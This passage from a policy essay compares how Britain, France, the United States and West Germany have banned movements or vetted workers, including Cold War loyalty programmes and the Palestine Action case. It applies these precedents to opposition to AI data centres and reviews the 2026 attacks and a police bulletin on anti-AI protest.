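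Five Court of Appeal judges reversed that decision on 15 June. According to the court's *Press Summary Huda Ammori v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), they thought the High Court should have given more weight to the Home Secretary's expertise in national security and to the growing seriousness of the attacks. The group worked through secret cells and had published an "Underground Manual" with advice on smashing things with a sledgehammer. It had never condemned the three attacks that officials classed as terrorism, and it had praised the people who took part.

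The Court of Appeal also explained why it thought the ordinary criminal law was inadequate, as UK Human Rights Blog's *Secretary of State for the Home Department v R (Ammori)* (2026) describes. The court reasoned that prosecutors can convict individuals after an attack, but the network survives and recruits others. Police can't use their investigative powers against a plot hidden so well that they have no grounds to investigate. A ban can disrupt the group's recruitment and fundraising even when police know nothing about its next target.

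This is a fair answer to people who think that conspiracy law is always enough. But the Home Secretary also counted as an advantage that a ban would let police use the new offences against supporters. The High Court thought her own policy prevented her from relying on this, but the Court of Appeal disagreed. Every ban has this advantage, so it can't help show which groups deserve one. Verfassungsblog's *The Judiciary Exits the Scene* (2026) argues that the ruling removes any meaningful legal constraint on banning a group for operational reasons, even if hardly any of its activities are terrorism.

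The appeal judges accepted that a significant number of people might now keep quiet about Gaza for fear of breaking the law. But they said people may still support the Palestinian cause, demand that Elbit close or demonstrate outside its factories, so long as they don't support the banned group. That distinction is harder to apply at a demonstration than in a judgment. If ministers banned a campaign called Stop the Data Centres, a resident who wrote those words on a placard to express her opinion would also be displaying the name of a proscribed organisation.

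More than 700 prosecutions of supporters could go ahead after the appeal, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Over 700 cases against Palestine Action supporters set to go ahead* (2026). Ammori then took the case to the Supreme Court, which heard it on 4 and 5 November. Her barrister said officials had classed only three of the group's 385 actions over five years as terrorism (The Jewish Chronicle's *Supreme Court defers verdict on Palestine Action ban appeal* (2026)). The judges had not ruled by early December, 17 months after the ban took effect.

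The French and British courts both found that a group had encouraged serious damage to property, but they reached opposite results. Palestine Action was more secretive than the French group, and the Court of Appeal found that its attacks had also injured people. The courts also assessed harm differently. The Conseil d'État decided for itself whether the harm so far justified dissolution, while the Court of Appeal relied heavily on the Home Secretary's forecast of future harm. The penalties also differ. In France it is a crime to keep a dissolved group going or to re-form it, but not merely to say that you support it.

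### What the United States can do

No American law lets the government ban a domestic group. Congress has defined domestic terrorism but has not made it a separate crime, and the list of Foreign Terrorist Organizations covers only foreign groups. In September 2025 President Trump signed an order that called antifa, a loose anti-fascist movement, a "domestic terrorist organization". The order did not make membership a crime, and a law that did so would almost certainly violate the First Amendment.

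The administration has also put pressure on domestic groups through National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7), which Trump signed on 25 September 2025. It directs the FBI-led joint terrorism task forces to investigate networks that foster political violence. Its priorities include politically motivated trespass and property damage, as well as rioting and assault. It also lists anti-capitalism as one of the common threads in recent violence, which gives investigators a reason to look at people's opinions. The attorney general may recommend groups for designation as domestic terrorist organisations, but the memorandum cannot attach new criminal penalties to that designation.

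NSPM-7 also tells the tax authorities to make sure that no tax-exempt group finances political violence. A charity that promotes crime can already lose its exemption, and would then have to tell its donors that their gifts are no longer tax-deductible. A federal statute forbids the president from asking the tax authorities to audit a particular group. But some donors may leave as soon as they hear of an investigation.

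Governments can charge a movement's members with conspiracy without banning the movement. In 2023 Georgia's attorney general charged 61 opponents of a police training centre near Atlanta under the state's racketeering law, which treats a group as a criminal enterprise. Prosecutors accused some defendants of arson, but others had run a bail fund. In September 2025 a judge said he would dismiss the racketeering charges because the attorney general had not obtained the governor's permission to bring them. Dismissal on that ground left open whether a protest movement can be a criminal enterprise.

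Sanctions are the closest thing to a ban. A 2001 executive order lets US officials freeze the property of designated terrorists and their supporters and forbid Americans to deal with them. JURIST's *US Treasury sanctions Palestine Action, two other groups over alleged terrorism ties* (2026) notes that this status is legally distinct from the list of Foreign Terrorist Organizations. Officials can also sanction an American group that supports a designated foreign one, as they did with the Holy Land Foundation, a Texas charity, in 2001. This gives officials who want to sanction a domestic movement a reason to look for a foreign link.

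The US government has recently sanctioned the European far left. In November 2025 it designated four groups as terrorist organisations, including Antifa Ost in Germany (Thomson Reuters' *U.S. designates four Antifa-linked groups as global terrorists and foreign terrorist organizations* (2025)). On 26 August 2026 it added Palestine Action, the pro-Palestinian network Masar Badil and the Italian technology collective Autistici/Inventati. Many security experts consider this focus on the far left disproportionate, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

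The collective Autistici/Inventati ran private email, blogs and mailing lists for activists. Its entry in OFAC's *Sanctions List Search* (2026) describes its business as data processing and hosting. The US government alleges that it helped a cell that attacked the Transalpine Pipeline in March and cut energy supplies to Austria, Germany and the Czech Republic (Il Sole 24 Ore's *Italian group added to US terrorist list*). The Jerusalem Post reports that Abolition Media, a website the collective hosted, published a denial of all the allegations.

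The collective stopped its services on 6 September, 11 days after the designation. *This Group Made Tech to Protect Users' Privacy. Trump Labeled Them Terrorists* (Bloomfield, 2026), an article in an openly left-wing publication, reports that the collective's users had ranged from Hamas to the Seattle Anarchist Book Fair. Bloomfield asks whether someone who posted on one of the collective's blogs could now face 20 years in prison, and finds little help in the official guidance. Sanctions are easy to defend if the collective knowingly helped to plan the pipeline attack, but if it only hosted the attackers' email, the same reasoning would apply to almost any email provider.

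### A movement with a few saboteurs

Suppose a movement against data centres has 20,000 members. Its leaders praise as heroes 200 members who cut cables and burn equipment. The other 19,800 only petition and march.

French ministers could probably prove provocation, because publicly justifying serious violence counts as provocation even if somebody else committed the violence. Whether judges upheld a ban would then depend on the effects of the sabotage. The ban would probably fail, as the one on Les Soulèvements did, if the saboteurs had wrecked fences and diggers, but judges would be much more likely to uphold it if they had cut off a system that dispatches ambulances.

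In Britain, the leaders' praise could count as encouraging terrorism if the damage was serious and meant to influence the government. The movement would have a better case against a ban than Palestine Action. Only three of Palestine Action's 385 actions, about 1 percent, counted as terrorism, but many of the others were also crimes, whereas 99 percent of this movement's members break no law. But if the Supreme Court agrees with the Court of Appeal, judges would give the Home Secretary wide latitude, and a ban might well survive.

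All 20,000 members would then have to leave or risk prosecution. If the police arrested 4,000 of them at random, they could expect to catch 40 saboteurs and 3,960 people who had only petitioned and marched. Arrests at demonstrations would probably catch even fewer saboteurs, because people who burn transformers have good reason to avoid the police.

The United States could prosecute the 200 but could not ban the movement. *Brandenburg* would probably protect the leaders' praise. The government could not imprison the marchers for belonging to the movement, but their organisation might lose its tax exemption, and investigators might read their messages.

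### When a movement is responsible

A movement, like a party, is plainly responsible for sabotage that its leaders plan or pay for. How its leaders use money, training and contacts is a better guide to its responsibility than the number of saboteurs, because a movement with only 200 saboteurs among 20,000 members could still spend half its money on them.

Leaders may also be responsible for attacks they could have stopped. French law attributes members' acts to a group if its leaders knew of them and did not take the necessary steps to stop them, given the means they had. The condition about means is important in a loose movement because a spokesperson can't give orders to a cell whose members she has never met, although a leader who controls the bank account can stop paying for petrol.

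Praise is weaker evidence, because people can praise an attack that they did nothing to cause. It becomes stronger if the leaders keep praising attacks as more follow, or if new saboteurs say that the praise persuaded them. Even then, it mainly shows what the leaders did. In a movement without elections, the marchers didn't vote for those leaders and can't vote them out.

If praise is the only link between the movement and the 200 saboteurs, the state should prosecute the saboteurs, along with any leader whose words amount to incitement, and leave the movement legal. The case for dissolving it would be much stronger if investigators found that the saboteurs depended on its money or recruits, and that new cells kept forming after each round of convictions. The government could then close the organisation and seize its money without making it a crime to hold up a sign with its name.

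## Loyalty programmes and the screening of workers in vital industries

A government can keep a movement's members out of certain jobs without banning the movement. Sometimes this is sensible, because an employee with the keys to a substation could shut it down without having to break in. But a loyalty programme screens employees for their political beliefs or associations, regardless of what they have done.

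The United States screened millions of people for loyalty early in the Cold War, first in the civil service and then in ports, unions and defence plants. West Germany screened applicants for public jobs, from teachers to train drivers, in the 1970s. The leaders who began the programmes, Harry Truman and Willy Brandt, each later admitted that his had gone badly wrong.

### How the federal programme worked

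In November 1946 the Republicans won control of Congress after accusing the Democrats of letting communists into the government. President Truman, a Democrat, signed an order the following March that covered about two million civilian employees of the executive branch and everyone who applied to join them. Its text, in the Truman Library's *Executive Order 9835*, sets out a procedure with four stages:

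1. Agencies sent the names of their staff to the FBI, which compared them with its files. For applicants, investigators also consulted police records, schools, former employers and the files of the House Un-American Activities Committee, which hunted for communists.
2. If they found anything "derogatory", they investigated the person in full, which usually meant questioning neighbours and colleagues.
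3. An employee who faced charges could answer them in writing and at a hearing, with a lawyer and witnesses, before a loyalty board of at least three officials from the same agency.
4. An employee who lost could appeal to the head of the agency and then to a central Loyalty Review Board.

A board could recommend dismissal if, on all the evidence, there were "reasonable grounds" to believe that the employee was disloyal. The order didn't define disloyalty. *The Administrative Law of McCarthyism* (Handler, 2026) uses the Review Board's archives to show that the Board at first interpreted the term in ways that protected employees. It told agencies that only present disloyalty counted, and that wanting a different economic system wasn't disloyal unless the person also favoured unconstitutional means. It also required the evidence of disloyalty to outweigh the evidence of loyalty.

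In April 1951, *Amending Executive Order No. 9835* (Truman, 1951) lowered the standard for dismissal to "a reasonable doubt as to the loyalty" of the employee. Reasonable doubt, which protects the defendant in a criminal trial, now counted against the accused. If the evidence on each side was equally strong, an employee would have kept her job in 1950 but lost it in 1952. The Review Board's new chairman, the former senator Hiram Bingham, had asked for the change because he thought a few very dangerous people couldn't be dismissed under the old standard.

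Many cases depended on the groups an employee had joined. The Attorney General listed organisations that he considered totalitarian, fascist, communist or subversive. He had no criteria to follow and gave the groups no hearing. Boards could count even "sympathetic association" with a listed group against an employee. Storrs (2015), in *McCarthyism and the Second Red Scare*, finds that roughly 280 organisations were listed and that very few of them did anything illegal.

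James Kutcher, who had lost both legs in the Second World War, worked for the Veterans Administration. It dismissed him because he had belonged to the Socialist Workers Party, a listed group that opposed Stalin, even though officials insisted that no one would lose a job solely for belonging to a listed group. A federal appeals court overturned the dismissal in 1952, holding that the agency had to consider all the evidence about Kutcher himself.

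The order also let the FBI withhold the names of its informants if it gave the employee's agency enough information to judge what they had said. Dorothy Bailey, who trained staff for the federal employment service, lost her job although nobody testified against her. At her hearing, the Review Board's chairman admitted that he didn't know who her accusers were. An appeals court upheld her dismissal in 1950, and the U.S. Supreme Court split four to four the next year, which left that ruling in place. The Review Board let agencies question FBI agents about how reliable an informant was. But Bailey was the person most likely to know whether a colleague wanted her job, and the agents couldn't tell her whether such a colleague had accused her.

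### Why the totals differ

Historians agree that the government screened several million people and dismissed very few, but their totals differ widely. Clay Risen's Portside article *What Happened the Last Time a President Purged the Bureaucracy* counts only Truman's programme. Storrs includes the Eisenhower years, and Handler's lowest figures cover only cases that reached a loyalty board.

| Count | What it covers | Resigned | Dismissed |
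|---|---|---|---|
| Storrs | Federal loyalty screening, 1947 to 1956 | About 12,000 | About 2,700 |
| Risen | Truman's programme, 1947 to 1953 | 6,828, including applicants who withdrew | 560 |
| Handler | Cases before loyalty boards, 1948 to 1953 | 2,162 | 200 to 300 |

Resignations are the hardest to count. Handler suggests that the highest figure may include people who left before an investigation began or after it ended, and nobody can know how many of them would have left anyway. Even the count of dismissals depends on whether a historian includes people whom agencies removed as security risks without questioning their loyalty.

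By Risen's figures, the government dismissed one person for every 8,500 checks. Handler gives much of the credit for this low rate to the Review Board's rules, which made agencies produce evidence. That is plausible, but the rate would also be low if nearly everyone was loyal.

Storrs argues that dismissals are a poor measure of the harm. Tens of thousands of people won their cases only after months of hearings and appeals, sometimes without pay. Of more than 9,300 employees whom the government cleared after a full investigation under the 1947 standard, at least 2,756 had their cases reopened under the 1951 standard. According to Time's *Some Were Disloyal*, an early official count of 6,344 employees who needed further investigation included 44 cases of mistaken identity, such as people who shared a name with somebody else.

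### What the Venona decrypts showed

The fear behind the programme had a basis in fact. In 1943 US Army codebreakers began to work on telegrams that Soviet officials in America had sent to Moscow, and they eventually read parts of more than 2,900. The government kept the project, called Venona, secret until 1995. The telegrams showed that Soviet intelligence had agents in the Treasury, in the wartime intelligence service and at Los Alamos, where scientists were building the atomic bomb.

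Haynes and Klehr (2017), in *Venona*, count 349 citizens and residents of the United States who had a covert relationship with Soviet intelligence. Investigators identified fewer than half by their real names. The codebreakers read only a fraction of the Soviet telegrams, so there were probably more agents. Benson and Warner (1996), in an official history also titled *Venona*, show that American communists gave the Soviet services a great deal of help. Many historians had played this down until the government released the telegrams.

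The NSA (1995), the US agency responsible for codebreaking, warned that a name in the decrypted Soviet messages was not certain proof that the person had worked for the Soviet Union. Some of those named were public figures whose loyalty nobody had questioned. Historians also disagree about how much damage the agents did, and most of the spying took place during the Second World War, before Truman's loyalty programme existed.

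The loyalty programme seems to have caught none of these agents, and Risen finds that it never uncovered a spy. The telegrams led the authorities to most of the agents they exposed between 1948 and the mid-1950s. The Review Board cleared William Remington, a government economist whom a former Soviet courier had accused of passing secrets, and he later went to prison for perjury. Supporters of the programme said that it deterred other spies, which is possible but can't be measured.

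Venona provides a good argument for excluding some people without a trial. The government couldn't use the telegrams in court without revealing that it could read them, so the FBI had to find other evidence or let a suspect go free. William Weisband, a linguist with the Army codebreakers, had told the Soviets about their work. The government suspended him in 1950 but never charged him with espionage. Leaving him in that job until prosecutors could prove their case would have been absurd. But investigators suspected Weisband because of what they had learned about him specifically, not because of a check on the political opinions of two million people.

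Membership of the Communist Party was weaker evidence of spying than it appeared. The party had about 75,000 members in 1938. If all 349 people in the telegrams had belonged to it then, they would have made up less than half of one percent of the membership, and even ten times as many agents would have made up less than 5 percent. Membership justified a close look at someone who handled secret codes, but hardly at someone who inspected food.

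### From disloyal employees to security risks

President Dwight Eisenhower replaced Truman's order in April 1953. *Executive Order 10450* (Eisenhower, 1953) required every employee to be "reliable, trustworthy, of good conduct and character" as well as loyal. An agency could keep someone only if doing so was "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security". Eisenhower also abolished the Loyalty Review Board and left the final decision to agency heads.

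Under this test, a loyal employee could still be a "security risk" because of a drinking problem, a communist relative or homosexuality. Officials reasoned that a foreign spy could blackmail a gay employee. A Senate committee had endorsed this theory in 1950, but its main example was an Austrian colonel who had spied for Russia before the First World War, and it found no American who had given up secrets in this way. The policy also strengthened a blackmailer's threat, since exposure would now end the employee's career.

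The historian David Johnson estimates that about 5,000 gay men and lesbians lost federal jobs in these years. According to Today in Civil Liberties History's *Civil Service Reports on Impact of Federal Loyalty Program*, the government reported that 8,008 security risks had left its service, 5,912 of them for reasons unrelated to loyalty. The programme had begun as a search for Soviet agents, but by then it was mostly removing people for other reasons. The civil service did not lift its general ban on gay employees until 1975.

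The U.S. Supreme Court stopped part of this expansion in *Cole v. Young* (1956). The government had dismissed Kendrick Cole, a food and drug inspector, over his alleged ties to communists. Eisenhower had relied on a 1950 law that let certain agencies dismiss people summarily to protect national security. The court held that the law covered only jobs that affected national security, so officials had to consider what harm someone in Cole's position could do. Handler describes the ruling as one of the court's most significant rebukes to the programme, because it limited the president as well as his officials.

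### Ports, unions and defence plants

Screening soon spread to private industry. Storrs cites a 1958 estimate that about a fifth of American workers faced some kind of loyalty test. Industrial screening was often meant to prevent sabotage or a crippling strike, so it is a closer precedent for restricting opposition to AI systems than the screening of civil servants.

After the Korean War began in 1950, the Coast Guard started to screen merchant seamen and dockers. The worry about ships carrying ammunition was reasonable, but a seaman who failed the screening could lose his livelihood without learning exactly what he was accused of or by whom. In *Parker v. Lester* (1955), a federal appeals court held that this violated the constitutional right to due process. The judges accepted that the government could keep dangerous men off ships, but required it to give seamen enough detail to defend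 themselves and a chance to confront their accusers.

Congress also worried about political strikes, which union leaders call to serve a party or a foreign power rather than to improve their members' pay. It had heard testimony that communists prolonged a 1941 strike at Allis-Chalmers, a Milwaukee manufacturer, to delay American arms production while Stalin was still Hitler's partner. In 1947 it required union officers to swear that they did not belong to the Communist Party and did not believe in overthrowing the government by force. A union whose officers refused lost access to the federal board that ran workplace elections and heard complaints against employers.

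The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the oath in *American Communications Association v. Douds* (1950). Chief Justice Fred Vinson argued that Congress wanted to keep commerce moving, not to suppress communist ideas, and that it could reasonably conclude that communist officers were more likely than others to call strikes for political reasons. A legislature worried about technicians at a data centre could use the same argument today.

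Five of the six justices who took part in *Douds* upheld the oath about membership, but the six split three to three over the oath about belief. Justice Robert Jackson voted to uphold the first and strike down the second. He thought Congress could act against a disciplined party under foreign direction but had no power to inspect a person's thoughts, and he wrote that it is the function of the citizen "to keep the Government from falling into error".

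The oath was a clumsy way to prevent strikes, because an officer could resign from the party, sign the next day and keep following the party's instructions. In 1959 Congress repealed the oath and made it a crime to serve as a union officer while belonging to the Communist Party or within five years of leaving it. Prosecutors used the new law against Archie Brown, an open communist whom San Francisco dockers had elected to their local's executive board.

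In *United States v. Brown* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the 1959 law by five votes to four. The Constitution forbids bills of attainder, laws that punish named people or groups without a trial. Chief Justice Earl Warren said that Congress could bar people from union office for acts that made them dangerous, and leave courts to decide who had committed them, but could not simply declare all communists dangerous. Australia's High Court had objected on similar grounds to a ban on communists in vital industries. The four dissenters replied that legislatures use such generalisations all the time, for example when they bar people with financial conflicts of interest from running banks.

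Workers with access to military secrets had a stronger claim to a fair procedure than to any particular job. William Greene was the general manager of a company that made equipment for the armed forces. In 1953 the Navy withdrew his security clearance, largely because of associations he and his former wife had in the 1940s. He could not manage the company without access to its contracts, and he ended up working as a draftsman for about a quarter of his old salary. The government relied on reports from people Greene never met, and the hearing board itself had not seen their full statements.

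In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled eight to one for Greene, holding that neither Congress nor the president had clearly authorised officials to take away a person's career on the word of witnesses he couldn't question. The court did not decide whether a law that clearly authorised this would be constitutional. The next year, President Eisenhower responded with an order giving contractors' employees a right to cross-examine witnesses, with exceptions for some secret sources.

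### What *Robel* decided

*United States v. Robel* (1967) is the most useful of these cases for AI because it concerned a worker in a vital plant who belonged to an organisation that the state considered dangerous. Eugene Robel was a machinist at a Seattle shipyard and a member of the Communist Party. A 1950 law made it a crime for members of such an organisation to work in any "defense facility". The Secretary of Defense designated the shipyard a defence facility in 1962, and prosecutors charged Robel the following year for continuing to work there.

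The U.S. Supreme Court struck down this part of the law by six votes to two. The provision covered members who paid their dues but took no part in the party's work, and those who didn't know of its unlawful aims or disagreed with them. It also covered every job at the shipyard, however little damage someone could do in it. Warren agreed that Congress could keep people who would sabotage production out of sensitive positions, but said it had to do so with a narrower law.

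Justice Byron White, who dissented, thought the court was gambling with national security. He argued that some party members might be harmless, but that Congress didn't have to wait to find out which ones. This objection is serious where a single act could cause a disaster, but it fits Robel's case badly. He had worked at the shipyard for more than ten years, apparently without incident and without hiding his politics, and when the authorities released him after his arrest, he went straight back to his lathe. Prosecutors would hardly have allowed that if they had feared sabotage.

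*Cole* and *Robel* distinguish screening applicants for a sensitive post from excluding a class of believers. To screen an applicant, an employer first works out what the holder of the post could damage, then looks for evidence that this particular person would damage it. Excluding a class means barring people from every job because of a belief or membership. *Parker* and *Greene* add that even someone in a sensitive post should learn the reasons for a refusal and have a real chance to answer them.

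### West Germany's decree against radicals

On 28 January 1972 Chancellor Willy Brandt and the premiers of the West German states agreed on a common policy for public employment. Every official had to be ready at all times to defend the free democratic basic order. Belonging to an organisation with anti-constitutional aims raised doubt about whether an applicant would do so, and this doubt would normally justify rejection. Left-wing terrorists were setting off bombs in those years, and some student radicals had talked openly of a long march through the institutions.

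The policy applied to train drivers and postal workers as well as to judges and police officers. Agencies routinely asked the domestic intelligence service what it knew about applicants. By a common estimate, they made 3.5 million such enquiries, rejected about 1,250 people (one for every 2,800 enquiries) and dismissed about 265 before the practice ended. Bavaria was the last state to give it up, in 1991. The numbers are uncertain because the states kept separate and incomplete records.

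Many of those affected belonged to the German Communist Party, a legal successor to the party that the Constitutional Court had banned in 1956. No government asked the court to ban the new party, but a minister could still penalise membership heavily by keeping members out of teaching, where the state was almost the only employer. The Constitutional Court upheld the duty of loyalty in 1975 but said officials had to judge each applicant individually.

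Dorothea Vogt taught German and French at a secondary school in Lower Saxony. The state suspended her in 1986 because she was active in the German Communist Party and had stood as one of its candidates. Nobody had complained about her lessons. In *Vogt v. Germany* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights held by ten votes to nine that her later dismissal had violated her freedom of expression and association.

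The majority accepted that Germany, given its history, could demand loyalty from its civil servants. But they objected that the duty was absolute and applied equally to every job, and to private life as well as work. Vogt's post involved no security risk. There was no evidence that she had tried to influence her pupils, and she would have found it very hard to teach anywhere else. The nine dissenters thought that national authorities were better placed to decide whether a communist should educate children for the state. The ruling gave less protection to people whom the state had refused to hire, since the court had rejected two such complaints in 1986.

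Brandt later called the decree a mistake. Lower Saxony's parliament expressed regret in 2016 and had a commissioner document what happened to those affected. In 2023 Winfried Kretschmann, then premier of Baden-Württemberg, publicly regretted the injustice that some people had suffered. He had nearly lost his teaching career in the 1970s because of his time in a Maoist group. Vogt got her job back and received compensation. Most of the others have received at most an apology, and some now live on smaller pensions because of the years they missed.

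### Measuring the silence

Loyalty programmes also affect people who never face a hearing. Researchers call this a chilling effect, and it is hard to measure because people who are afraid to speak may also be afraid to admit it to an interviewer. In 1951 the psychologists Marie Jahoda and Stuart Cook interviewed about 70 federal employees in Washington who had no charges against them. Many in this small sample had become careful about what they read, whom they met and which groups they joined.

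The best-known survey is *The Academic Mind* (1958), by the sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Wagner Thielens. In 1955, interviewers questioned 2,451 social scientists at 165 American colleges. Nearly half showed signs of apprehension, such as worrying that a student might pass on a distorted version of what they had said in class. Far fewer admitted to changing what they did, and only 9 percent had toned down a piece of writing to avoid controversy. Fear did not always keep teachers quiet, since many of the most worried were also politically active.

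Samuel Stouffer's national survey of 1954 found that 13 percent of Americans felt less free to speak their minds than they used to. In 2019 the political scientists James Gibson and Joseph Sutherland put the figure at about 40 percent. A 2024 survey of American academics by the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, found that 35 percent had recently toned down their writing, compared with 9 percent in 1955. The samples differ, but social pressure seems able to silence more people than a loyalty programme does, so it would be wrong to blame the programmes for all the caution of the 1950s.

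Other evidence comes from behaviour. Storrs describes how civic groups lost members, people hesitated to sign petitions, and the number of applicants for civil service jobs fell sharply and took a long time to recover. The government also lost people who had given it accurate advice. Several American diplomats in China had warned during the civil war that the communists would win. After the communists won, critics treated the warning as sympathy for communism, and the State Department pushed out John Service, John Paton Davies and others. Risen argues that they might have raised the right objections to the war in Vietnam. Nobody can test that, but their former colleagues had seen that people could lose their jobs after making unwelcome predictions.

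### Vetting in 2025 and 2026

Some current screening is acceptable. American port workers still need a security card, but the government now checks their criminal records, immigration status and possible links to terrorism, and those it turns down can appeal. Operators of nuclear power plants must check the background and psychological fitness of anyone who wants to enter sensitive areas alone. The standard American questionnaire for security clearances has long asked whether applicants have belonged to a group dedicated to terrorism, and whether they knew of its purpose or meant to further it. That wording closely follows the distinction in *Robel*.

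Other recent practices are closer to the 1947 loyalty programme. Handler reports that the FBI has used polygraph tests to assess employees' loyalty to President Trump, and that the administration has sought to move many civil servants into a new category that would let it dismiss them at will. In April 2025 Trump wrote that officials who refuse to advance his policy interests should no longer have a job. An elected president is entitled to have lawful policies carried out, so his complaint has some force when an official actually refuses. But a test of personal loyalty also flags officials who would have carried out those policies.

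A federal hiring plan of May 2025 also introduced essay questions for applicants, one of which asked how they would help advance the president's executive orders and policy priorities. The administration later told agencies not to reject people for leaving that question blank, and unions challenged it in court. Several of the president's orders promote AI, so an applicant for a software testing job who thought the government was adopting AI too quickly would have to wonder whether to say so.

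Germany has returned to the subject because of the AfD. In July 2025 the interior ministry of Rhineland-Palatinate announced that the party's members would generally be excluded from the state's civil service, then stressed that officials would examine each case individually. *Vogt* suggests that individual examination is much easier to defend than a general exclusion.

No government appears to ask staff at data centres what they think of AI. But under the presidential memorandum of June 2026, American agencies may help AI companies vet their personnel. The memorandum does not specify which questions may be asked, so the companies and agencies will largely decide which are acceptable.

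### An engineer and a civil servant

Suppose an engineer applies to run the power and cooling systems of a data centre used to dispatch ambulances, a job that would let her stop the service from a keyboard. A background check finds that she rented a garage where a clandestine cell kept incendiary devices, and her messages show that she knew what was inside. The company should refuse her the job without waiting for a criminal conviction. But it should tell her why, because someone else may have rented the garage in her name.

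A second applicant belongs to a movement of 20,000 people, 200 of whom sabotage equipment. If that is all the company knows, there is a 1 percent chance that she is one of the 200. That chance might justify asking her whether she has ever helped to damage a facility, if the post would allow one person to cut off an ambulance service. It would not justify rejecting her, let alone dismissing other members of the movement who work in the canteen or the accounts department.

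An applicant who has written that people ought to sabotage data centres is a harder case. Under *Brandenburg*, the state usually can't imprison him for an abstract argument. But being refused a job at the controls of a data centre is a much smaller burden than prison, and what he wrote is directly relevant to what he might do there. The employer should ask him about it and could reasonably turn him down if he still held that view. If he had instead called for parliament to close the data centre, that would not be evidence that he might sabotage it.

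Suppose the welfare agency asks its civil servants whether they support a pause on AI. The answers wouldn't help it find saboteurs, because a saboteur would lie, and someone who wants companies to stop building more powerful models can still process claims conscientiously with the present one. Prominent AI laboratories have also called for slower development, so by asking the question the agency could exclude some of the people who understand the technology best.

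The agency would also hear less about the system's errors. A caseworker who distrusts the system is more likely to notice when it refuses valid claims, but she would have a good reason to keep quiet after a few colleagues have failed the test.

An employer may sometimes consider political views. A minister who wants to expand the use of AI can choose an adviser who agrees with her. American courts allow this for posts where shared politics are necessary to do the job well, but not for ordinary staff. The agency can also discipline a caseworker who refuses to use the system at all, without asking why she objects to AI.

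Even good vetting will miss some people. Edward Snowden held a top-secret clearance when he copied a huge number of files from the NSA in 2013. The agency responded by requiring two people to be present for some of the most sensitive work on its systems. A data centre could require the same for any command that shuts down a vital service. The rule would restrain a saboteur who had never joined an organisation, an engineer who had taken a bribe, or a tired one about to make a mistake.

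## How governments misjudge the threat

Before a government restricts organised opposition, it needs to estimate how dangerous the opponents are, whereas a data centre can require two people to approve a shutdown without knowing who its enemies are. Governments have often overestimated this danger, usually by suspecting far too many people. But there have been real attacks on AI companies and the infrastructure they depend on, and any estimate should start with those.

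### The attacks so far

At about four in the morning on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It set fire to an exterior gate (Lozano and Oyekanmi, *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*, 2026). Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. He then allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down (CP24, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*, 2026). Nobody was hurt at either place. Moreno-Gama had written about AI and "our impending extinction". Prosecutors allege that he had travelled to California to kill Altman (US Department of Justice, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026).

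*Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) describes the awkward questions the attack raised for two campaign groups. Both groups share some of the fears in Moreno-Gama's writings, but so do many AI researchers. The federal press release describes the alleged acts of one man.

Earlier that month somebody shot at the front door of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note reading "No data centers". The note gives a motive but doesn't identify a group. In June the authorities disrupted an alleged plot to kill senior officials at UFC Freedom 250, a martial arts event at the White House. According to The Soufan Center's *A Year of Monitoring* (2026), the plotters had a range of grievances, including the water that data centres use.

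The heaviest direct damage to data centres came from a foreign state at war. In March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike close to a third site, in Bahrain, damaged it. The attacks cut power to the servers, and water used to fight the fires damaged some equipment.

In September 2025 saboteurs set fire to two pylons in Berlin, cutting off power to about 50,000 customers in the south-east of the city, some of them for more than two days. In an anonymous letter, the attackers said they had aimed at technology and defence companies in a local science park. In January 2026 another arson attack left about 45,000 households in the city without power in freezing weather, some for more than four days. The Volcano Group claimed that attack in a letter that mainly opposed fossil fuels but also condemned AI's energy consumption.

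As far as anyone has shown publicly, only one recent attack came from a movement that campaigns openly. In July 2026, members of Extinction Rebellion in the Netherlands threw balloons filled with hydrogen peroxide and acetic acid at a Microsoft data centre. Police can deal with that under ordinary criminal damage law.

These attacks are serious, and local officials have good reason to be afraid. The treasurer of Saline Township in Michigan resigned in May, citing death threats over a data centre. But an army and clandestine cells did the worst physical damage, and banning lawful campaigning would not have stopped either.

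### What the police wrote

Police in Philadelphia had begun to worry before the attacks of 2026. On 4 December 2025 the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center circulated a bulletin about data centres. The center is a fusion center, an office inside the city's police department where federal, state and local police share intelligence. Sledge and Biddle (2026) published the bulletin in June in *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI*.

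In the bulletin, analysts wrote that domestic violent extremists were "likely interested" in attacking AI data centres and listed "disruptive First Amendment activity" as an indicator of the risk. The First Amendment protects only lawful speech and assembly, so they were treating lawful protest as a warning sign. They admitted having no specific information about plans to attack data centres in the area. Some of their evidence was very thin, including a Facebook meme and references to the war against thinking machines in the science fiction novel *Dune*.

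Some of the bulletin's evidence was stronger. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that users of a local anti-capitalist blog and other sites had discussed ways to disrupt data centres, including burning them down or visiting them with explosives. Police should look into somebody who writes about taking explosives to a data centre. But that post is evidence about its author, and the analysts used it to support a forecast about extremists in general. They wrote that extremists would "likely escalate" their targeting of data centres, although they knew of no earlier local attack. They had "medium confidence" in their assessment of the regional threat.

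Sergeant Eric Gripp, a police spokesman, declined to discuss the bulletin but defended the centre's work. He said its officers routinely analyse public information about many possible targets, and that the assessments are meant to make other agencies aware of risks and do not treat protected speech as a crime. This is a reasonable defence of reading public posts, but a less convincing defence of the list of indicators, because an officer in another city who receives the list will probably look harder at protesters.

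The agency could also point out that violence did follow within months. The bulletin was right about the general mood. But its warning concerned data centres near Philadelphia, so nobody could have used it to protect the two private homes, in California and Indiana, that attackers targeted in April.

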